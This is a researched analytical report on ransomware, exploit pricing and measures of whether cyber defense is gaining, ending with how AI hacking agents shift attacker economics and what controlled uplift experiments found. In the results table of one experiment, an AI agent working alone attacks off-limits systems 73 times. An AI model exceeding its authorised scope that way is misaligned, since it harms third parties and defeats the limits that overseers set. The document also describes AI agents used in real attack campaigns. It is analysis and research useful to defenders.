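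Verizon's percentages cover only breaches whose entry route is known, and an organization that has deleted its logs may never learn how an intruder got in. A single campaign can also make a yearly share jump. In 2023 the Cl0p gang used one zero-day flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring files, to reach between 2,000 and 3,000 organizations directly or indirectly.

The mix also depends on whose cases are counted. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that vulnerability exploitation declined among its cases in the second quarter of 2026, while phishing and other ways of tricking staff became the most common methods. Coveware's data cover only extortion, and many of its clients faced gangs that specialize in deceiving employees by telephone.

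### Who pays a ransom

Coveware's yearly average fell every year, from about 77% in 2019 to 24% in 2025. It was 23% in the first quarter of 2026 and reached a new low in the second. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports a slight rise in the third quarter, within the usual variation. Coveware credits the long decline to better backups and more disciplined decisions by executives. It warns that its data describe its own cases and are not a representative sample of the market.

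A survey by the security company Sophos shows no such fall. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that, among victims whose data was encrypted, 48% paid the ransom, close to the average of the past four years. The survey covered 2,158 managers in 17 countries whose organizations had been hit within the previous year (Sophos, *State of Ransomware Report 2026*, 2026).

The two companies calculate payment rates for different groups of victims. Sophos's 48% covers only victims whose data was encrypted, which happened in 56% of the attacks it asked about. If none of the other victims paid, the share of all victims who paid would be 0.56 × 0.48, or 27%, which is close to Coveware's figure. Coveware also includes cases in which criminals only stole data and threatened to publish it. In the second quarter of 2026, 15% of those victims paid, so part of the long decline in Coveware's payment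 rate probably reflects the growth of that kind of extortion rather than victims who cannot use their computers becoming less willing to pay.

Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) follows the gang Cl0p through a series of campaigns that relied on data theft alone. Coveware estimated the shares from its own cases. The last column is each share multiplied by the number of organizations affected.

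| Product attacked by Cl0p | Year | Organizations affected | Estimated share that paid | Implied number that paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | More than 100 | Nearly 25% | About 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100–150 | Nearly 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo | 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | None recorded |

The payment rate for MOVEit was a tenth of the rate for Accellion, but more victims probably paid because the attack reached so many more organizations. By the Cleo campaign, reaching many organizations no longer made up for the low payment rate. Victims had learned that criminals often keep stolen data after being paid, and that paying does not remove the legal duty to report a breach.

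Small samples can exaggerate changes like these. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that the share of the security company GuidePoint's clients that paid ransoms fell in a year from 50% (nine of 18) to just under 21% (six of 29). The gangs' total from these clients fell only from about $2.2 million to $1.9 million, because they attacked more clients and the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000.

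These payment rates don't measure how often attackers get in. A hospital that restores its files from a backup and refuses to pay has limited the damage, but it was still breached. GuidePoint counted a record 2,760 victims in the third quarter of 2026, and *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a separate count of 2,830, also a record.

### What a zero-day costs

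Brokers buy exploits for undisclosed flaws, mostly to resell them to governments, and some publish what they will pay. Citing one broker, Crowdfense, Healey and Jain report that prices have been rising. They reason that when owners patch quickly, old exploits stop working and attackers must keep buying new ones. Protections like those Microsoft added to Windows would also raise prices, since an attacker may need several flaws where one used to be enough. Rising prices would then mean that well-defended systems have become harder to attack.

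However, brokers may advertise offers that never lead to sales, and they gain publicity by naming large sums. Prices also rise when more governments want to buy, even if the software is no harder to break. Zero-day prices are therefore the weakest evidence of a trend among the five measures, though the reasoning behind using them is sound.

The price criminals will pay for an exploit also depends on how much they expect victims to pay. The exploit Cl0p used against Accellion reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, and Coveware thinks the campaign earned tens of millions. The same exploit would be worth much less to a gang that expected nobody to pay, so prices could fall because more victims refuse to pay rather than because software is weaker.

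AI makes vulnerability prices even harder to interpret. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard, to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) cites an estimate of about $20,000 for finding the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw with Mythos, and says that the cost of acquiring vulnerabilities has not fallen as fast as the speed of discovery has risen. If cheaper discovery eventually lowers prices, the drop will be little evidence of how well anyone defends a network.

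Access to weak targets has become cheaper. Criminals sell each other access to companies they have already broken into. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) puts the average price at $439, down 69% from $1,427, and attributes the drop to an oversupply of AI agents that automate the first break-in. Flashpoint sells threat intelligence, and the drop might partly mean that sellers are now offering smaller victims. Zero-day prices can easily move in the opposite direction, because they concern systems that are difficult to enter.

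### Are defenders gaining?

Jason Healey of Columbia University, who has twice worked on cybersecurity at the White House, leads a project that tries to judge the overall balance from indicators like these. It defines winning as a lasting shift of advantage away from attackers. Attackers have held the advantage since computers were moved out of locked rooms. *Is Defense Winning?* (Healey, Jain and Dab, 2024) quotes a verdict from the 1970s, two decades before SATAN, that no known team of testers had ever failed to break in.

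The project sorts its indicators into threat, vulnerability and consequence. For each indicator, the researchers state which way they would expect it to move if defenders were gaining, then check whether figures from different companies move that way. They care more about the direction of a trend than its exact values.

By July 2025 Healey and Jain saw progress on threat and vulnerability but little on consequence. Among applications scanned by the security company Veracode, the share with none of the flaws on a standard list of serious web flaws rose from 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025, after a decade of slow improvement. Google had halved the number of memory flaws in Android. Yet the Cyentia Institute found that companies reported about 6.5 times as many incidents per quarter as in 2008, and that the median loss was about 15 times higher. Of the consequence indicators Healey and Jain had data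 for, only insurance payouts for catastrophic incidents were clearly falling.

Healey and Jain explain the contrast partly by competition among criminals, in which better defenses drive out the weakest groups and leave "fewer but fiercer predators". Later evidence doesn't fit this expectation. Pogorelec reports that more ransomware groups were active in the third quarter of 2026, and no group accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases. A supporter of the framework could reply that police operations have broken large gangs into smaller ones, which would also count as progress. But if both consolidation and fragmentation can count as progress, neither is a strong test of the framework.

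Bruce Schneier called the project "really good, and important, work" in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (2025). One of his readers objected that a metric means nothing unless people can measure it independently and compare it across time. Healey and colleagues concede much of this, writing in their slides that they "cannot do rigor yet (or ever)" and that many indicators are ambiguous alone. But they argue that policymakers need something good enough for now, and that several ambiguous indicators can be informative together if they agree.

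The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Many of the figures come from the same pool of customers, organizations that can afford investigators and testers, and the series for undetected time and time to exploitation both come from Google. Some of the evidence, such as faster exploitation and the shift from stolen passwords to exploits, counts for defenders only under a favorable interpretation. Brookings' *How do we know when cyber defenses are working?* argues that there is "no playbook" for this kind of measurement, using the example of Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid that the Ukrainian response team said it had stopped.

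The consequence figures have problems too. Reported incidents could rise even if each computer had become safer, because more laws now require companies to report breaches and companies depend on many more computers than in 2008. Healey and Jain hope that incidents will one day fall while the use of technology grows, as some economies have grown while emitting less carbon. Checking that would require dividing incidents by some measure of the technology in use, and the published series don't include that adjustment.

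Cyentia's figures by company size are more informative than the total. Since 2008 the largest companies have become a third less likely to have an incident, while small businesses have become twice as likely. This fits Slayton's view that the balance differs between organizations. Free tools may have contributed to these opposite trends, but so could many other changes.

### Why the series cannot judge a single tool

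Most of the tools came out before these data series began. Verizon's reports start in 2008, Google's figures for time to exploitation in 2018 and Coveware's figures in 2019, so none of them covers the period before SATAN or Metasploit was released. The first Mandiant value used here is from 2011, the year Delpy released Mimikatz. Mandiant's figures also leave out most of Mirai's victims, because they were owners of cameras and home routers, who do not hire Mandiant.

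Even a data series that covered the right years would mix a tool's effect with much larger changes. Cryptocurrency let criminals collect money from strangers in any country, which made it worthwhile to attack organizations whose data nobody else would buy. Ransomware then shortened the median time to detection and increased losses, whatever tools the attackers used. Companies also moved their files to cloud services, where a stolen login may be all an intruder needs. The Silent Ransom Group, which extorted money from American law firms in 2026, posed as technical support in calls to staff and sometimes sent people into the offices. Coveware counts those intrusions in the same statistics as ones that depended on published exploits.

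The time that intruders stay undetected fell by more than 95% while Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike became standard equipment for criminals. The tools should not be credited with that drop or blamed for the rise in reported incidents. The long-run data are more useful for ruling out sweeping claims. Large companies became less likely to suffer an incident, which should not have happened if free tools had made defense hopeless. The median organization still needs six weeks to patch a flaw that attackers are known to use, so publishing attack tools does not reliably get weaknesses fixed.

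The yearly reports do not yet cover the autumn 2026 surge. Mandiant's latest edition describes investigations from 2025, and Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. If Verizon keeps the same reporting period, its 2027 edition will stop at the end of October 2026, in the middle of the ARTEX campaigns.

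## What the record predicts for AI agents, and where the comparison breaks down

The yearly reports end too early to cover AI agents, but the history of the older tools supports a forecast that later data can test. The table divides it into five predictions about AI hacking frameworks up to the end of 2028, with rough cutoffs.

| Prediction | Earlier cases behind it | Result that would contradict it |
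|---|---|---|
| Attackers use a popular new framework within two months of its release | ISS, Metasploit, React2Shell code | Popular frameworks usually go six months without turning up in an attack |
| Attempts grow much faster than the success rate against hard targets | Mirai, published exploit code | Complete attack logs show both growing at the same pace |
| Most break-ins start from a known flaw that the owner could have fixed | EternalBlue, Mirai | Most break-ins in a large sample start from a zero-day |
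| The typical organization takes weeks to patch a flaw under attack | Kenna's repair data, WannaCry | The median falls below one week |
| Withdrawing a tool brings no lasting fall in attacks | Exchange exploit code, Cobalt Strike | Attacks fall after a withdrawal and stay down for a year |

The main reason to rely on the five is that none of them depends on how a tool works inside. Attackers prefer the cheapest profitable method, anyone can copy published software for free, and many owners still have nobody assigned to install patches. ARTEX came out after all the cases in the middle column and has followed the pattern so far: attackers were using it within weeks, and copies kept circulating after it was withdrawn. In November 2026 Britain's NCSC also found that attacks with AI agents were not novel. Donn Parker had announced an earlier break with the past over SATAN, but he conceded within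 a month that it had not come.

The forecast relies on famous cases, though, and most became famous because attackers used the tool. Kenna's data recorded no attacks on 80% of the vulnerabilities with public exploit code. The first prediction therefore covers only popular frameworks, and attackers will probably ignore many of the others. The third covers only where break-ins start, because the harm can spread further, as when NotPetya moved from unpatched machines to patched ones.

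### Why most people escape attack

Most people ignore some security advice, yet few suffer serious harm in a given year. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley explained this by the cost of attacks to criminals. He noted that two billion internet users would outnumber even two million criminals by a thousand to one. A criminal who works for money has to choose a target, get in and turn the access into cash. The average gain, counting failed attempts, has to exceed the cost of all those steps.

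Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a small company has a 2% chance of success and would bring in $5,000, for an expected return of $100. A skilled person whose time costs $2,000 would lose $1,900 on average, and so would leave the company alone. An attacker using an agent that makes the same attempt for $50 would earn $50 on average. Running it against 1,000 such companies, the attacker would spend $50,000, break into about 20 and collect about $100,000. The agent is no better at breaking in than the person, but about 20 companies that no one would have attacked are now victims.

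An attack breaks even when its success rate equals the cost of an attempt divided by the gain. In this example, that rate falls from 40% for the person to 1% for the agent. A cost of $50 per agent attempt is realistic, since full-length attempts at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks cost about $1 to $85.

Cheap attempts also make it easier to choose targets. Herley thought security researchers had studied this step least, because an attacker can't see from outside which companies would pay off. If one company in 1,000 would yield the $5,000, the human attacker, who spends $2,000 per attempt, needs a visible sign that is about 670 times as common among those companies as among the rest. The agent's owner, who spends $50, needs a sign only ten times as common. Herley compared the task with medical screening. Mammograms, which have decades of research behind them, come back positive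 about 14 times as often for women who have breast cancer as for women who don't. With a sign that good, the human attacker would still lose money, but the agent's owner would get back about $71 for every $50 spent.

Herley called an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost, as with spam. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, he observed that criminals who put effort into each victim must look for unusually valuable ones, because they can reach so few. Attacks by AI agents fall between the two kinds. Doubling the number of targets still doubles the cost, because each run costs money, but the cost per target is low enough to make ordinary companies worth trying.

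Defenders can therefore still win by raising that price or lowering the return. Herley suggested creating fake bank accounts to waste criminals' effort. In the example, if half of the companies that looked promising were decoys, the chance of success would drop to 1% and the expected return to $50, which only covers the cost of the run. For the same reason, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) describes the mass attacker as facing the combined effort of all users, not just that of the weakest. A company that fixes its obvious flaws makes the next mass attack slightly less profitable.

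Herley's argument covers only people who attack for money, whereas a spy agency may accept any loss to read one ministry's mail. Herley also treats breaking in as the smaller part of the job. Stolen bank passwords were cheap because thieves ran short of people willing to move the money. Ransomware has since made it easier to turn a break-in into money, but Coveware's clients now pay much less often than they did in 2019, and AI agents do nothing to reverse that. If thousands of attackers start attacking the same companies, the gain from each company will presumably fall as well.

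### Agents that adjust to the target

Unlike a Metasploit module, an agent changes its approach when an attempt fails. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that this changes which software is worth attacking. An exploit costs much the same to develop whether ten companies use the vulnerable program or ten million do, so attackers concentrated on popular software. A factory's home-made ordering system was fairly safe because no other company used it. It loses that protection once an agent can examine it for the price of a run.

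Home-made programs pose the most serious challenge to the prediction that victims will mostly have known flaws, because they have no entry in the CVE list and no vendor to issue patches. An owner may install every update and watch the network, and still have a flaw that nobody has looked for. Some supposedly hard targets may have seemed hard only because nobody bothered to attack them. The Italian report of agents linking low-impact flaws also weakens the prediction.

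Adaptation also weakens Hutchins and colleagues' argument that reusing tools makes attackers easier to detect. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to vary their methods and behave like ordinary logged-in users, which would evade rules written for known attacks. The agents of 2026 have mostly been noisy and easy to recognize, but their owners had little reason to make them quieter while the attacks were succeeding.

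Older tools also improved only when someone worked on them, as Metasploit's contributors did by adding exploits. An AI framework can become more dangerous without any change to its code, even after its author abandons it, because users can connect a better model on the day it comes out. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold increase per year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which is an almost sixfold increase per year. Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend by a wide margin.

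### When both sides search harder

Defenders can run the same models. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, which Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, contains a simple model of what happens when both sides put more effort into finding flaws. A system has N flaws that nobody knows about. The attacker searches hard enough to find A of them and the defender hard enough to find D. If both find the same flaw, the defender fixes it and the attacker gains nothing. The attacker can expect to be left with

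S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

zero-days, which is the number the attacker finds multiplied by the share that the defender missed. The table works this out for a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Zero-days if the defender searches equally hard | Zero-days if the defender finds only 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 25 | 18.8 | 22.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 45 |
| 75 | 18.8 | 67.5 |
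| 95 | 4.8 | 85.5 |

In the middle column, more effort on both sides helps the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. When both search little, they rarely find the same flaw, so the defender's work removes almost nothing that the attacker has. Once both search hard, the defender also finds most of the attacker's flaws, leaving few that only the attacker knows. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and find the same pattern in land war, where a front has gaps until there are enough troops to cover it.

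Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain. Relaxing these assumptions did not change the basic shape of the result. Defenders do better if both sides find the same flaws, and two sides using the same AI model would probably find many of the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automated discovery "ambiguous". They thought defense would win in the long run if defenders could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

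The model's weakest point as a guide to 2026 is that it removes a flaw as soon as the defender finds it. By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, and users then had to install the patches. A defender can be well into the favorable half of the curve for finding flaws and still have hundreds of them unpatched. The model also counts zero-days, but an intruder may need only one, so a fall from 25 to five could prevent fewer break-ins than one might expect.

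The right-hand column has no turning point, because every increase in the attacker's effort adds to the attacker's stock if the defender's effort stays the same.

### Organizations that stay behind

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone (August 2025), argues that much of the economy consists of "trailing-edge organizations," which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. It cites a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained staff in security in the past year. Spending little on defense may have been sensible when attackers seldom targeted these organizations, but the falling cost of attempting an attack removes that justification.

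Murphy and Stone's main example of why money and warnings are not enough is Equifax, an American credit reporting company. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, announced a serious flaw. Equifax received a government alert and patched its systems within days, but missed one old application. Intruders entered through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. The company took 76 days to notice the intrusion. An audit some years earlier had found eight faults in how Equifax handled patches and had recommended an accurate inventory of its systems.

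Murphy and Stone concede that AI could have helped here, because a program that catalogues machines by watching network traffic might have found the forgotten application. They also expect customers of large software makers to benefit when those makers use AI to fix their products. But every company has its own mixture of old systems, and somebody has to connect the new tools to them and pay to keep them running. Most organizations raise their security spending only after an attack. Murphy and Stone warned that a wave of attacks would leave organizations competing for the same scarce specialists, and by mid-November 2026 incident response firms were turning some victims away.

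Murphy and Stone also expected AI to make it harder to tell who was behind an attack. So far, CrowdStrike and Unit 42 have linked several campaigns to China, partly because the attackers left their controllers and working files exposed. These attributions are weak evidence against the prediction because they leave out the attacks that investigators couldn't trace.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that, to catch up, defenders need agents that attack as well as those of criminals, who can run open-weight models that no provider controls. Defenders could then learn which flaws intruders would use first. They propose training the attacking agents in cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real networks where it is clear whether an attack has worked. These agents would never leave the audited ranges, and developers would release only agents trained on the results to find and repair flaws.

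This proposal combines Farmer and Venema's case for SATAN with a version of Parker's controls. Keeping an agent on a guarded server, as with Mythos, makes the controls easier to maintain, but the two kinds of agent are harder to separate. GLM 5.3 turned Firefox's published fixes into working exploits, so an agent that writes good repairs already produces much of what an attacker needs. The proposal would also help software makers more than companies like Equifax, which had a list of its faults for years and did not act on it.

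### Experiments with people

Field reports can't show how an attacker would have done without AI, but an experiment can. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that the research organization RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. All 157 participants attempted three complete attack exercises, and half of them had AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by five for technically trained people. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI.

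The differences were generally too small to rule out chance. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than it helped them finish. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those people had to ask at least three more times.

These results were out of date within months. The same team gave the exercises to Claude Code, an agent program, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. Chatbot users still had to understand the advice and carry it out, but with the agent, the user's own skill hardly mattered.

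A Chinese experiment tested experienced people on a more open task. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 penetration testers by experience and randomly chose one of each pair to use Claude Code with a cheap DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network and report what they found. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

| Result | 20 testers without AI | 20 testers with AI | Agent alone |
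|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of confirmed findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 testers | 13 testers | No |
| Best score, weighted by severity | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Attacked systems that were off limits | 2 testers | 15 testers | Yes, 73 times |

This comes close to a direct measurement of uplift. Everyone worked on a machine running Kali, a version of Linux that includes the standard hacking tools, among them Metasploit, so the group without AI had most of what earlier releases could offer. The group with AI was more than four times as likely to get inside. The researchers put the model fees at about $7.50 a person.

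Working alone, the agent found more flaws than the average tester with AI, but it never got past the outer machines. It kept working on a site that led nowhere, when a person might have told it to move on. One run with a cheap model is weak evidence that agents need people, and RAND's agents did not need them. But RAND's exercises had a defined goal, whereas Yu and colleagues let the testers decide what was worth pursuing.

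Of the 13 testers with AI who got inside, 12 went in through the same application. Two of the three who got in without AI used a different route, which no AI user managed to open. If attackers using the same AI model tend to try the same things first, defenders who run that model against their own networks will learn where to look. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this overlap between what attackers and defenders find favors defense. It would not protect against attackers who try something else, and the testers without AI made 16 findings that nobody in the AI group made, 11 of them serious.

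A contest run by Hack The Box, a security training company, suggests that AI helps experts more than beginners, the opposite of RAND's tentative result. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not, over three days and 36 challenges. Experienced teams did much better with agents, while less skilled teams did worse. But the organizers did not assign the agents at random, so the beginners who used them may have differed from the start from those who did not.

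None of these studies had a defender who could notice the attack and respond. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests will need one, and that testing only attacks misses whatever AI does for defenders. A live defender would presumably make both groups less successful, perhaps especially the AI group, which was noisier. In other ways the tests were harder than real crime, because a criminal can keep trying for weeks and doesn't care which systems are off limits. But the participants never had to pick a victim or collect any money, the steps that Herley thought held most criminals back.

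The experiments also gave everyone the same few targets, so they measure success per attempt but not the number of attempts. They inform only one of the four factors in the formula for yearly harm. The other three still depend on estimates, which Murray and colleagues tried having language models produce in place of experts. A single operator with ARTEX changes those three factors most.

### How recent forecasts have fared

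NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, made the most precise official predictions, because British intelligence analysts assign a probability range to each term they use for likelihood. The agency called it "almost certain", meaning at least 95%, that AI would make intrusions more frequent and intense. It expected this to come mainly from improvements to existing methods. It also predicted a divide between systems that kept up and a large number that did not. Its November 2026 findings agree with the first two predictions, but the same agency made both assessments.

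The NCSC's forecast was less accurate on autonomy. It judged fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027, which on its scale means a chance of 25% to 35%, and said skilled people would have to stay involved. By July 2026 Unit 42 was describing a campaign that its operator had started with one instruction and left to run. The forecast holds only if that attack was not "advanced". Arguably it was not, since the campaigns of 2026 relied on familiar weaknesses and a person made the main decisions in the ten-hour ransomware attack. The NCSC had also expected only the most capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. Open-weight models have since narrowed the gap between those states and other attackers faster than the NCSC's wording implied.

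In April 2025 Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and asked how each would change as AI improved from its level then to one beyond its current limits. He listed 44 likely effects, some favoring attackers and others defenders. He thought AI was more likely to increase the number of attacks than their severity, and events in autumn 2026 fit that so far. He also warned that if a few AI systems come to defend most networks, a weakness in one of them could expose many organizations at once, though nothing in 2026 has tested this.

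The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Two months later Mythos was helping Mozilla fix hundreds of flaws, and by August attackers were using ARTEX. Both developments are consistent with the report's caution, but such an open forecast doesn't help a hospital decide what to buy.

The errors in these forecasts were mostly underestimates of how quickly AI agents would improve. AISI had to shorten its doubling-time estimate within three months, and RAND's novices failed at exercises that an agent would soon finish in an hour. Of the five predictions drawn from older tools, the one about hard targets is the most likely to be wrong in the same way. It is based on the NCSC's judgment and a handful of investigated campaigns, and nobody has published a test of the newest models against a well-run network whose staff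 were trying to stop them.
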